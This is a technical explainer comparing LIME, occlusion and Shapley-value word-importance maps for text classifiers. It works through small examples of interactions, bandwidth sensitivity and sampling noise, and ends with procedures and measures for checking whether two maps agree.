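Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how closely the surrogate matches the classifier on the altered copies, and showing this to the user. The software helps by returning R², the share of the weighted variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. It also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original text. In the four-word example at the default bandwidth, R² is only 0.47, and the surrogate predicts 1.06 for a text that the classifier scores at 0.9. The prediction can exceed 1, the maximum for a probability, because a linear model does not restrict its output to valid probabilities.

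A poor fit matters because people tend to read the coefficients as predictions about edits. The package's README file, which uithub mirrors, encourages this. It describes a newsgroup message that the classifier assigns to atheism with a probability of 0.58, where "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.11 towards that class. The README's advice is to subtract both weights to find the expected probability without the two words. (The result is 0.33, although the README prints 0.31.)

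The coefficient for "superb" also doesn't match the effect of deleting the word. The surrogate predicts that deleting it would lower the classifier's score by 0.25, but the score doesn't change. Deleting "superb" and "brilliant" together should lower the score by 0.50, but actually lowers it by 0.7. The surrogate overestimates the first effect and underestimates the second because its coefficients are a compromise across all fifteen copies.

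Feature selection also changes the scores. If we asked the software for only two words, it would keep "superb" and "brilliant" and fit a new surrogate to just those two. Their scores would fall from 0.25 to 0.21, although neither the classifier nor the text had changed.

### What the coefficients measure

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. They give an exact formula for these values, which depend on the classifier, the text and the bandwidth. The scores in the four-word example are these limits.

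The formula is easiest to interpret when the bandwidth is very large and the text is long. Let A(w) be the classifier's average score over all the altered copies that contain the word w. The LIME score of w is then approximately:

3 · (A(w) − the average of A over all the words in the text)

A word scores highly if the classifier's output tends to be higher when that word is kept than when other words are. LIME therefore measures a word's average effect across many versions of the text with words removed. The word's effect in the full text contributes little to the score, since the original is only one of 5,000 samples.

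In the four-word example, A is 0.844 for "superb" and "brilliant", 0.706 for "tight" and 0.650 for "film", the same order as the LIME scores. The approximation is too inaccurate to estimate the scores themselves in such a short text, and would give "film" a score of −0.33. Its errors shrink in longer texts, roughly in proportion to 1/d.

At the default bandwidth, copies closer to the original get more weight. In the four-word example, copies missing one word have 58% of the total weight, and copies missing two or three have nearly all the rest. A much smaller bandwidth would shift more of the weight to copies missing one word. According to ELI5, another implementation of LIME, a neighbourhood of a different size can produce the opposite explanation, so the bandwidth needs its own checks, which are described later.

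Mardaoui and Garreau also show that LIME is linear in the model. If a classifier's score is the sum of two functions, its LIME map is the sum of their maps, apart from sampling noise. This makes some complicated models easier to analyse. A random forest, for example, averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its LIME map is the average of the trees' maps. Linearity also explains why "tight" scores exactly 0.1 more than "film" in the running example.

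They tested the theory on a small decision rule for Yelp reviews. The rule returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. They ran LIME 100 times with its default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, and the results closely matched the formula. The three words in the rule scored clearly higher than the rest, and "food" scored highest. For a long text and a very large bandwidth, the formula gives about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two words. "About" and "everything" get positive scores even when "food" is in the review, because they determine the output in the many copies of the review that lack "food".

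### Linear models and TF-IDF

Some classifiers represent a text by its TF-IDF values, which stands for term frequency and inverse document frequency. A word has a high TF-IDF value if it occurs often in the text and in few other documents. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau study, the calculation starts by multiplying the number of times the word occurs in the text by:

log((N + 1) / (n + 1)) + 1

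Here N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, a word like "the" that occurs in every review has a factor of 1, while a word that occurs in only nine has a factor of about 5.6. The last step divides all the values for a text by the same number, so that their squares add up to 1.

It is better to think of TF-IDF as part of the classifier, although Mardaoui and Garreau list it as the first step of LIME. The LIME package sends ordinary strings to whatever function the user supplies, so the same code works with a neural classifier that never computes TF-IDF values.

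For a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of TF-IDF values, a perfect explanation is available. Each word contributes its weight in the model times its TF-IDF value. Mardaoui and Garreau show that the LIME score is approximately:

1.36 × the word's weight in the model × its TF-IDF value

The factor is above 1 because deleting words raises the TF-IDF values of those that remain. With the factors above, for instance, "the" has a value of 0.18 in the two-word text "the superb", and deleting "superb" raises it to 1. The increases are much smaller in longer texts. On average, a word's value in the copies that contain it is about 1.22 times its value in the original.

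Since the factor is the same for every word, LIME ranks the words in the same order as their true contributions. This is good evidence that LIME works on a simple model, but the derivation is approximate and assumes an infinite bandwidth, a long text, and no word with a dominant TF-IDF value. In tests on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words, the result also held well at the default bandwidth, but at a bandwidth of 0.05 it overestimated the size of the scores.

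The result applies to the number that the user gives LIME to explain. Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, but it usually outputs probabilities, and the conversion between them is not linear, so a LIME map of the probabilities need not follow the 1.36 rule. Switching from probability to log-odds can even change the order of the words in a LIME map, because LIME combines scores from thousands of texts and the conversion stretches those scores by different amounts. The switch never reorders signed occlusion scores.

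### Limits of the theory

The proof that the coefficients settle down comes with an estimate of how many samples are enough. Suppose we want the coefficients to be within ε of their final values, with a probability of at least 1 − η. For a classifier that returns probabilities, the required number of samples grows in proportion to:

d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the first term by 512. The bandwidth has an even larger effect. At the default of 0.25, the second term is e¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁶⁹, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a run with 5,000 samples.

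Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the estimate is far too pessimistic, and their experiments support this. On reviews of about 30 distinct words, the scores from repeated runs stayed close to the predicted values with 5,000 samples but varied widely with 50. These experiments used simple models whose correct maps were known, so they don't show how many samples a large neural network needs.

The theory also leaves out feature selection, which the software applies by default. Mardaoui and Garreau turned it off in their experiments. With selection on, even the linearity result can fail, because the ten words the software picks for the sum of two models may differ from the ten it picks for either model alone.

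## Why occlusion and LIME rank words differently

Occlusion and LIME disagree about "superb brilliant tight film" because its words interact, meaning that a word's effect depends on which other words are present. Occlusion measures that effect only in the full text, whereas LIME combines it across many shortened copies.

### Comparing two words at a time

Occlusion needs only two texts besides the original to rank "superb" against "tight", one with each word deleted. It subtracts each altered text's score from the same original score, so the word whose deletion leaves the lower score ranks higher. The text scores 0.8 without "tight" and 0.9 without "superb", so "tight" ranks higher.

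LIME in effect repeats this comparison with other words missing as well. Take any selection of the other words, and make one copy by adding "superb" and another by adding "tight". It follows from the formula that Mardaoui and Garreau derived that LIME ranks "superb" higher if the copies with "superb" have the higher weighted average score. Each copy counts by its share of the samples times its weight. (This ignores sampling noise and feature selection.)

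| Other words present | Score with "superb" | Score with "tight" | Difference | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant, film | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.054 |
| brilliant | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.021 |
| film | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 | 0.021 |
| none | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 | 0.008 |

Occlusion uses only the top row. LIME uses all four, and at the default bandwidth the weighted differences add up to +0.010, which puts "superb" first. The top row has the largest weight, but the differences in the bottom two rows are six times as large.

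### Redundancy and conjunction

"Superb" and "brilliant" are redundant, since either one alone raises the score by 0.7. "Superb" therefore has an effect only in copies of the text that lack "brilliant". Occlusion never removes both words, so it doesn't measure that effect. In LIME, copies without "brilliant" carry 38% of the total weight, and "superb" gets a score of 0.252, or 36% of the 0.7.

A conjunction is the opposite case, where two words have an effect only together. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad at all" a score of 0.9, which falls to 0.1 if "not", "bad" or both are deleted. Occlusion therefore gives each word a score of 0.8, and the two scores add up to twice what the words contribute together.

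The LIME scores come from the same three equations as in the first example, with new numbers on the right. Here u is the coefficient of "not" and "bad", v is the coefficient of "at" and "all", and c is the intercept after subtracting the constant 0.1:

All copies: 0.3763c + 0.4676u + 0.4676v = 0.1034

Copies with "not": 0.2338c + 0.3631u + 0.2585v = 0.1034

Copies with "at": 0.2338c + 0.2585u + 0.3631v = 0.0433

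With unrounded numbers, u is 0.512 and v is −0.063. At infinite bandwidth they are 0.333 and −0.067. LIME gives "not" a lower score than occlusion does because many copies lack "bad", and "not" has no effect in those copies. A larger bandwidth gives such copies more weight, which lowers the score further.

The redundant pair moves in the other direction, from 0.252 at the default bandwidth to 0.408 at infinite bandwidth. The two cases mirror each other because "superb or brilliant" can be written with a product:

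max(s, b) = s + b − s · b

The product s · b is a conjunction. LIME's word weights are a linear function of the model's output, so a redundant word's share of the effect is 1 minus a conjunct word's share. At the default bandwidth, the redundant word's share is 0.36 and the conjunct word's share is 0.64.

In "not bad at all", both methods rank "not" and "bad" first, so they differ only in the size of the scores. Adding a word with its own effect can change the order. Suppose a classifier gives any version of "tight and not bad" with words removed a score of 0.1, plus 0.4 if "not" and "bad" are both present and 0.35 if "tight" is present, and scores the full phrase by the same rule. Occlusion gives "not" and "bad" 0.4 each and "tight" 0.35. LIME gives "not" and "bad" 0.256 each and "tight" 0.319, so "tight" ranks third under occlusion but first under LIME.

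The gap between the methods persists in longer texts. In a 20-word text with the original "not bad" rule, LIME at the default bandwidth still gives "not" and "bad" scores of 0.52 each. Only the spurious scores of the words the rule ignores shrink, to about −0.001.

### Repeated words

By default, LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, whereas occlusion usually deletes one at a time. For example, suppose a classifier returns 0.9 if a text contains "funny" and 0.1 otherwise. Deleting any one word from "funny clever funny film" leaves at least one "funny", so the output doesn't change and occlusion gives every word zero. LIME treats both occurrences of "funny" as a single feature and gives it a score of 0.8.

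If LIME treated each occurrence as a separate feature, the two copies of "funny" would be redundant in the same way as "superb" and "brilliant". Each copy would score 0.288 at the default bandwidth if the classifier ignored the placeholder that LIME inserts.

Occlusion and LIME can rank words differently even when the words do not interact. Suppose a text contains "funny" twice and "clever" once, and each "funny" adds 0.25 to the score while "clever" adds 0.35. Occlusion deletes one copy at a time, so it ranks "clever" first. LIME deletes both copies of "funny" together, so it ranks "funny" first with 0.5. This disagreement is not evidence about the classifier, and it disappears when occlusion also deletes both copies together.

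### Occlusion as a limiting case of LIME

The two methods are more closely related than their procedures suggest. Suppose we fit LIME's surrogate only to the original text and the d copies that lack one word. The surrogate has d word coefficients and an intercept, so it has as many unknowns as there are scores and can match every score exactly. For the original text this gives:

β₀ + β₁ + … + β_d = f(x)

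The copy without word j has the same sum, minus that word's coefficient:

β₀ + β₁ + … + β_d − βⱼ = f(x without j)

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves βⱼ = f(x) − f(x without j), which is the occlusion score. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) includes this result in a framework that covers 26 explanation methods, all of which measure how removing parts of the input affects the model's behavior.

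Shrinking the bandwidth brings LIME closer to this case, because a copy with two words missing loses weight much faster than a copy with one missing. Copies with one word missing also lose weight relative to the original text, but this doesn't affect the result because the surrogate can match all d + 1 scores exactly.

The fit has to include the original text, and the LIME software ensures that it does. Without it, there would be one fewer equation than unknowns, and the copies with two words missing would determine the remaining unknown. In "not bad at all", the scores of "not" and "bad" would then approach 0.667 instead of 0.8, and those of "at" and "all" would approach −0.133 instead of zero.

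The ridge penalty also has to be off. Mardaoui and Garreau warn that it can matter at small bandwidths, where the weights of the copies become tiny. In a 20-word text, a copy missing two words has around 1% of the weight of a copy missing one only once the bandwidth falls to about 0.015. At that bandwidth, a default run has only about 12 copies per word that lack that word alone, each with a weight of about 0.24. A penalty of strength 1 then pulls the coefficients noticeably towards zero, and at still smaller bandwidths it shrinks them almost to zero. It is therefore better to get occlusion scores by running occlusion itself, which takes 21 queries for this text.

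### Shapley values as another average

Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, also average a word's effect over different contexts. If words are added to an empty text one at a time, a word's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's score when that word is added, taken over all possible orders. "Superb" raises the score by 0.7 only if it is added before "brilliant", which happens in half of the orders, so its value is 0.35. "Not" raises the score by 0.8 only if "bad" is already there, so its value is 0.4.

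The table compares these values with those from the other methods. Its last row shows the effect of adding one word to an empty text, the reverse of occlusion.

| Method | "superb" | "tight" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| LIME, ν = 0.25 | 0.252 | 0.155 | 0.512 |
| LIME, infinite bandwidth | 0.408 | 0.158 | 0.333 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Word added to an empty text | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

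Covert and colleagues show that every method in this table amounts to fitting an additive model with a particular choice of weights. To obtain Shapley values, a copy that keeps k of the d words needs the weight:

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. In a four-word text, copies with one or three words have a weight of 0.25, and copies with two words have a weight of 0.125. The empty and full texts have infinite weight, so the additive model must match the classifier exactly on both. Shapley values therefore add up to the classifier's score on the full text minus its score on the empty text, which is 0.8 in both examples. LIME by default gives the empty text almost no weight, and its scores have no fixed total.

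Giving every possible copy the same weight produces the Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power. It equals the Shapley value in both examples, but the two differ when more words are involved. If a score depends on three words being present together, each word's Shapley value is a third of the effect and its Banzhaf value is a quarter, while occlusion gives each word the whole effect. LIME at infinite bandwidth does not give Banzhaf values, because its default sampling does not make every copy equally likely.

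Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of these summaries, mainly because it divides the whole effect among the features and accounts for interactions, but they concede that it can be hard for users to interpret and slow to compute. An exact calculation for 20 words requires scoring about a million texts. The better choice also depends on the question. A developer who wants to know what deleting "superb" would do should use the word's occlusion score of zero, because its Shapley value of 0.35 does not predict the result of that edit.

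### When the methods must agree

Occlusion and LIME give the same scores if the classifier's output is additive in the words:

f(x) = c + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

Here zⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 if it is absent. Deleting word j always lowers the score by wⱼ, so its occlusion score is wⱼ. LIME's surrogate has the same form as the classifier and can fit every copy without error, so its coefficients are also w₁ to w_d at any bandwidth, as are the Shapley values. The match between occlusion and LIME assumes that both methods delete the same units and that LIME reports every word, uses no ridge penalty, and has enough different copies to determine all the coefficients.

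Occlusion and LIME can agree on the ranking under a weaker condition. A logistic regression on the presence of words is additive in the log-odds but not in the probability. Still, if word i has a larger coefficient than word j, a copy with i but not j always has a higher probability than the matching copy with j but not i. Every row of a table like the one for "superb" and "tight" would then have the same sign, so the two methods would rank the words in the same order, apart from sampling noise, despite giving them different scores.

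So converting log-odds into probabilities cannot by itself make the two methods order words differently. If both methods use the same words and remove them in the same way, and LIME has no sampling noise, a reversal shows that the words interact. But the methods can also agree on the order when words interact, as they do for "not bad at all", where the classifier depends entirely on an interaction.

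### Finding the cause of a disagreement

*GRANITE* (2026) starts from two sources of disagreement between explanation methods, namely how they treat interactions and how they account for correlations between features. Correlations matter for methods that replace a missing feature with values typical of the data. Occlusion and LIME with plain deletion don't use such values, so the main structural reason they differ is how they treat interactions. If either method fills gaps with words suggested by a language model, correlations between words can also cause disagreement.

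Huang and colleagues write that LIME captures interactions by removing several words at a time. This is true only in a limited sense, because the surrogate has no term for two words acting together and spreads their joint effect over separate coefficients. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) compared such additive explanations with the known contributions in synthetic models. Every explainer's error grew with the number of features and with the number and degree of interactions. A disagreement between occlusion and LIME can therefore reveal that an interaction exists, but neither map shows which words are involved.

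We can test a pair of words for redundancy or conjunction with one more query. We delete both words and compare the fall in the score with the sum of their occlusion scores. A fall larger than the sum is a sign of redundancy, and a smaller one is a sign of conjunction. Deleting "superb" and "brilliant" together lowers the score by 0.7, while their occlusion scores add up to zero, so they appear redundant. Deleting "not" and "bad" together lowers it by 0.8, while their occlusion scores add up to 1.6, which points to a conjunction. Testing one word against all the others in an 18-word review takes 17 extra queries. The test can miss redundancy among three or more words, because deleting two leaves at least one in place.

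The result of the pair test can depend on whether it uses probabilities or log-odds. Suppose the score without two words is 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, and each word multiplies the odds by 16, which adds 4 to the base-2 log-odds. The odds are then 16 to 1 with one word, a probability of 0.941, and 256 to 1 with both, a probability of 0.996. Deleting either word lowers the probability by only 0.055, while deleting both lowers it by 0.50, so the words look redundant. In log-odds, deleting either word lowers the score by 4 and deleting both lowers it by 8, so the two effects add up exactly. The test is worth repeating in log-odds before concluding that the classifier treats two words as substitutes.

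Interaction detectors can also report interactions that a model was not built to have. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) tested iBreakDown, a method that looks for interactions behind individual predictions. About 71% of the explanations in its benchmark contained interactions, but iBreakDown also found some in additive models.

Sampling noise is another possible cause, and it affects only LIME. If the disputed words swap places when we rerun LIME with a different random seed, their order in LIME's ranking is unreliable. For short texts, we can remove the noise. A text of 12 distinct words has 4,095 altered copies, fewer than the 5,000 texts that LIME scores by default, so we can query them all and use each one's exact sampling probability in the fit.

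The effects of damaged inputs are hard to separate from interactions between words. The classifier may respond arbitrarily to LIME's altered copies of the text because they are out of distribution. Mathematically, this response is also an interaction, since a word's effect depends on how much of the text remains. A useful check is whether the interaction also appears in nearly complete texts.

The pair test helps distinguish word interactions from damage to the text because it never removes more than two words. If it shows an interaction large enough to explain the reversal, damage is unlikely to be the cause. If it shows almost no interaction, the disagreement must come from copies with more words missing, and either damage or an interaction among several words could be responsible. Repeating both maps with a mask token instead of deletion can help decide between them. If the reversal disappears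 under masking, it probably depended on how the classifier handled the broken text. If it remains, it is better evidence of a real interaction, though both kinds of altered text may be unfamiliar to the classifier.

The damage also has to be uneven to change the ranking. For example, a classifier might be additive when most of a text is intact but return 0.5 for every fragment with more than half its words missing. In the pairwise comparison, those fragments would contribute differences of zero, and the differences from the remaining copies would all have the same sign. LIME's scores would change, but its ranking would still match occlusion's.

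## Checking whether a map is stable

A word-importance map can change even when the classifier stays the same. LIME generates new randomly altered copies of the text each time it runs, so its scores vary from run to run. The scores also depend on settings such as the bandwidth and on how the text is phrased. Using more copies reduces only the variation between runs.

### Variation between runs

The spread of a LIME score over repeated runs shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many queries. The spread comes from the part of the classifier's behaviour that a linear surrogate cannot reproduce. If the classifier is additive in the words, a surrogate that includes every word fits every perturbed copy of the text exactly, and it hardly matters which copies LIME draws.

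Changing two weights in the running example makes the order of the words less secure:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.6 · max(s, b) + 0.2 · t

The full text still scores 0.9. With unlimited samples at the default bandwidth, LIME gives "tight" a weight of 0.247 and "superb" 0.216, a gap of 0.031. With 5,000 samples, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.006 from run to run, so "tight" practically always ranks higher. With 500 samples, the standard deviation is about 0.020, and "superb" ranks higher in about 6% of runs.

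In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) examined how much the sample count matters for real text classifiers. They explained predictions by BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, using between 1,000 and 7,000 samples. They compared each map with the one from the default 5,000 samples, using a similarity score where 100% means the maps are identical.

| Dataset | Mean similarity | Median | Lowest |
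|---|---|---|---|
| GB | 82.0% | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| S2D | 84.0% | 84.4% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 71.5% | 70.4% | 67.3% |

The maps differed most on longer texts. On IMDB, even small changes in the sample count altered the maps considerably when the count was below 4,000. Burger and colleagues leave the cause open, but random sampling is the obvious candidate, since LIME's scores converge to fixed values as the count grows. Their comparison does not measure how much two default runs differ, but their maps probably agree better than these averages suggest, because a run with 1,000 samples has more than twice the noise of a default run with 5,000.

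They also criticise earlier work, such as Sinha and colleagues' 2021 study, for greatly overstating LIME's instability by using only 500 samples. Noise is about three times as large at 500 samples as at the default of 5,000, so results from such small runs are weak evidence about LIME at its default setting.

Feature selection also adds variation. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples per run. Lasso selected five of the 30 features in each run, but it chose only three features consistently across runs. The paper also tested lasso on a linear formula with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.7. In about 20% of runs, lasso picked the third feature before the second. An ordinary regression on all three features would have recovered the weights exactly every time, which is another reason to turn feature selection off when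 comparing maps.

### Sensitivity to the settings

Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's coefficient for the word "came" in one text against the bandwidth. The coefficient was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Someone using the default of 0.25 would conclude that "came" counted towards the class, and someone using 0.1 would conclude the opposite. Both conclusions could be correct, because each bandwidth averages the word's effect over a different neighbourhood. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose between the bandwidths.

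The changed version of the running example shows how the top word can depend on the bandwidth:

| Bandwidth | "superb" and "brilliant", each | "tight" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| infinite | 0.35 | 0.25 |

These are the limits for unlimited samples, so none of the differences come from sampling noise. As before, a wider bandwidth raises the scores of the redundant words. The order changes at a bandwidth of about 0.30, slightly above the default. In the original example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.1, it changes at about 0.16.

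Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) say in *BayLIME* that the best available strategy is to try several settings and see whether the explanations make sense, though they admit that this invites error and bias. It is a bad way to set up a baseline, because it selects maps for their plausibility. Choosing the bandwidth with the steadiest maps is also risky. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that LIME's maps of images settled with fewer samples at larger bandwidths, so a search for stability would favour wide neighbourhoods even if the question is about small edits to the text.

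The replacement for missing features is another setting that can be varied. Tan and colleagues replaced parts of images with one of five plain colours or with the part's own average colour. Even with more than 2,000 samples, maps made with different replacements agreed on the most important region less than 70% of the time. Sampling noise was large in these experiments and may account for part of the disagreement.

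### Rewording the text

Burger and colleagues also showed that editing a text can reorder LIME's top words even when the meaning and predicted label stay the same. In one case, a word moved from third place to eleventh.

If the LIME map changes when a text is reworded, the cause may be the classifier rather than LIME, because the classifier may rely on different words in the new version even if the label stays the same. Comparing occlusion maps of the two versions helps to check this, since occlusion has no sampling noise. If the occlusion scores change too, the classifier has responded differently to the new wording. If only the LIME map changes, we should first compare the change with the variation between LIME runs on the original text. A change much larger than that variation suggests that the rewording affected how the classifier responds to copies with many words missing, which occlusion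 does not test.

### Stabilised versions of LIME

S-LIME sets the sample count automatically. It adds features to the surrogate one at a time, and at each step it compares the two features that correlate best with the remaining error. A statistical test estimates whether the leading feature would lead again in a fresh sample. If the lead is too small, S-LIME increases the sample count and starts again:

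new n = n · (z_α / z_p)²

Here z_α is the threshold for the chosen significance level (1.645 for 5%) and z_p is the value the current lead reached. If a lead reaches only 0.84 with 1,000 samples, the formula gives about 3,800 samples.

Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a neural network that predicts sepsis from patient records with 600 features. They measured the overlap between the top five features of two runs as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Over 20 runs with 1,000 samples each, LIME's average overlap was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. S-LIME's averages were 1.0 and 0.78, but it could use up to 100,000 samples per run.

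S-LIME needs such a cap because more samples cannot separate two features with equal effects. "Superb" and "brilliant" would have exactly the same LIME score with unlimited samples, so their order in any one run is random. Zhou and colleagues addressed only sampling noise and left the choice of settings to the user. Their experiments did not include text.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME, which leaves LIME's scores as they are and adds a credible interval to each. This is a range that should contain, with a stated probability, the value the score would approach as samples increase. In one of the paper's examples, the intervals overlapped after 100 samples, so it was unclear which feature mattered most, but after 2,000 samples one feature clearly led.

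They also estimate how many samples an interval of a given size needs. The total is:

n = 4 · s² · z² / (π̄ · W²)

W is the margin on each side of the score, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The other two numbers, the surrogate's weighted average squared error (s²) and the average weight of the copies (π̄), come from a small first batch. The formula assumes that each word is present in half of the copies, independently of the others, which is not how LIME samples text. In the changed example, s² is 0.0065 and π̄ is 0.376, so the formula gives about 2,700 samples for a margin of 0.01. The score for "superb" actually needs about 5,500, so it is better to treat the formula as a first guess.

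Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of samples grows without limit, the width of the intervals shrinks to zero, but the misfit of the linear model remains. In the original example, the interval around 0.25 for "superb" can therefore become as narrow as we like, even though deleting the word doesn't change the classifier's score.

GLIME changes how LIME draws the copies. Ordinary LIME wastes queries by drawing many distant copies and giving them little weight. GLIME-Binomial draws each copy with a probability that already includes its weight, so it counts all copies equally. Both methods approach the same scores, but GLIME-Binomial usually needs fewer samples.

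Building the weights into the sampling, as GLIME does, probably helps less for text than the image results suggest. In the image settings that Tan and colleagues studied, a copy that lacks half of 20 regions has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so nearly all the samples contribute almost nothing and the ridge penalty dominates the fit. Under LIME's default for text, a copy that lacks half its words has a weight of 0.50. In the four-word example at the default bandwidth, GLIME's approach would reduce the variance of the gap between "superb" and "tight" by only about a quarter. Tan and colleagues still found GLIME steadier than LIME on 100 IMDB reviews with a DistilBERT classifier, most clearly at small bandwidths.

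Their image results also show why stability alone is weak evidence of a good map. At a bandwidth of 0.25 with 128 samples, the top 20 regions of GLIME-Binomial's maps had an average overlap of 0.95 between runs. But under the method's formula, the chance that a given region is missing from a sample at that bandwidth is about one in nine million. Nearly all 128 samples would then be the unaltered image, which gives no information about which region matters. The high overlap may just reflect how the software orders tied scores.

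BayLIME, a different method from BayesLIME, averages LIME's estimate of each score with a prior estimate, giving more weight to the prior when there are few samples. The prior does not depend on the random copies or the bandwidth, so it makes the result less sensitive to both. Without an informative prior, BayLIME is about as sensitive to the bandwidth as LIME. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking the prior from other explanation methods or from explanations of similar inputs. However, a LIME map that includes another method's scores is no longer an independent baseline for judging that method.

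Deterministic variants of LIME avoid random copies. DLIME, from 2019, uses clustering to find training examples near the input and fits its linear model to those. Zhou and colleagues point out that this requires access to the training data and works poorly when few examples lie nearby. Fixing LIME's random seed also gives the same map every time, but it only hides the noise, since another seed might rank the words differently.

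*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) fits the linear model to pairs of points on either side of the boundary where the predicted label changes. It ranked best for stability in 12 of 18 tests on tabular data, against baselines that included LIME and GLIME. It relies on tiny numerical changes to the input, which have no direct equivalent for words. It also describes the nearest boundary between labels, whereas LIME describes how the score changes around the input. A more stable map from ABLE is therefore not a better estimate of LIME's scores.

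### How occlusion maps can vary

Occlusion always sends the classifier the same d + 1 texts, so if the classifier is deterministic, the map is the same every time. The map still depends on how we remove a word, but we can't detect this by rerunning occlusion with the same removal method.

Repeated runs do matter if the model is not deterministic. Many language-model services generate their answers partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different labels. Suppose a model answers "positive" with the probabilities in the original four-word example, and the service returns only the label. If we send each text 100 times, the standard error is 0.03 for the full text (estimate 0.9) and 0.04 for the text without "tight" (estimate 0.8). The occlusion score of "tight" is then 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05, so it is barely distinguishable from zero.

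LIME seems more resistant to this kind of noise, but mostly because it makes more queries. If every query in the four-word example has random noise with standard deviation σ, the scores from a single occlusion pass have a standard deviation of 1.41σ. LIME with 5,000 samples reduces this to about 0.04σ. Occlusion reaches almost the same figure if it also uses 5,000 queries, sending each of its five texts 1,000 times.

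The classifier may also change, for example when a company retrains it. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random initialization of the layers on top of a pretrained language model. For texts that both classifiers gave the same label, the study compared the top quarter of tokens in their maps, using the same overlap measure as Zhou and colleagues. The average overlap was 0.65 for KernelSHAP, a sampling method for estimating Shapley values, and ranged from 0.56 to 0.68 for three gradient methods. The study did not test occlusion or LIME.

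The paper treats the low overlap as a failure of the explanation methods but also suggests redundancy in the text as a possible cause. If a review contains several words of praise, two classifiers can reach the same label by relying on different ones, and each map may be accurate for its own classifier. Two maps are therefore comparable only if they describe the same version of the model.

### A procedure for repeated runs

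The following steps measure the sampling noise in a LIME map and then check the settings separately:

1. Record the model version, the removal method, the bandwidth and the sample count. Turn feature selection off.
2. Run LIME on the same text with ten different random seeds, starting at 5,000 samples.
3. Report each word's mean score and its standard deviation over the ten runs, such as 0.216 and 0.005 for "superb" in the changed example.
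4. Compare the gaps between neighbouring words with how much those gaps vary from run to run. If a gap is not clearly larger than its variation, or the words swap places, multiply the sample count by four and repeat.
5. Stop when the ranking settles or the query budget runs out, and report any words that still swap places as tied.
6. Repeat the map at a smaller and a larger bandwidth, and with another removal method. Report any changes in the ranking separately from the sampling noise.
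7. If the model is not deterministic, send each of occlusion's texts several times as well, and report the spread of those scores.

The standard deviations matter because ten runs can easily miss an unstable order. In the changed example with 500 samples, "superb" overtakes "tight" in 6% of runs, so ten runs will more likely than not show no swap. Comparing the gap of 0.031 with the standard deviation of 0.020 would still reveal the problem. The extra runs also improve precision, since the average of ten maps with 5,000 samples each is about as precise as one map with 50,000.

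## Measuring agreement between two maps

Averaging several runs gives a LIME map steady enough to compare with an occlusion map of the same text. Both maps must score the same words for the same class and treat signs the same way. Jain and Wallace recorded only the size of the change when they left out a word, so a word that counts heavily against the class ranks near the top. In a signed LIME map, the same word would come last. Mixing the two conventions creates disagreement unrelated to the classifier.

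### Six measures based on interviews

Krishna and colleagues asked their 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between two explanations. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Eighteen also checked the order of the top features, and 19 checked their signs. Sixteen compared particular features, for example whether salary mattered more than credit score in a loan decision. All but one said that scores are not comparable between methods, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

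The six measures follow these answers. In the table, k is the number of top words, d is the number of words in the text, and the last column gives the average result for two maps with random orders and signs.

| Measure | What it computes | Random maps |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k words that are in both top-k lists | k/d |
| Rank agreement | Share that are in both lists and in the same position | 1/d |
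| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists and have the same sign | k/(2d) |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same position and sign | 1/(2d) |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over a chosen set of words | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs from a chosen set that both maps put in the same order | 1/2 |

The top k words are those with the largest scores, regardless of sign.

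These measures are easy to misread without knowing how much two random rankings would agree. On COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features and treated a feature agreement below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement. Two random rankings would share 5/7 of their top five features on average, or about 0.71.

In the four-word example, occlusion ranks "tight" first and LIME ranks "superb" or "brilliant" first, so feature agreement for the top word is 0. For the top two words, the result depends on how the software breaks the three-way tie for second place in the occlusion map. Feature agreement is 0.5 if "superb" or "brilliant" takes second place and 0 if "film" does.

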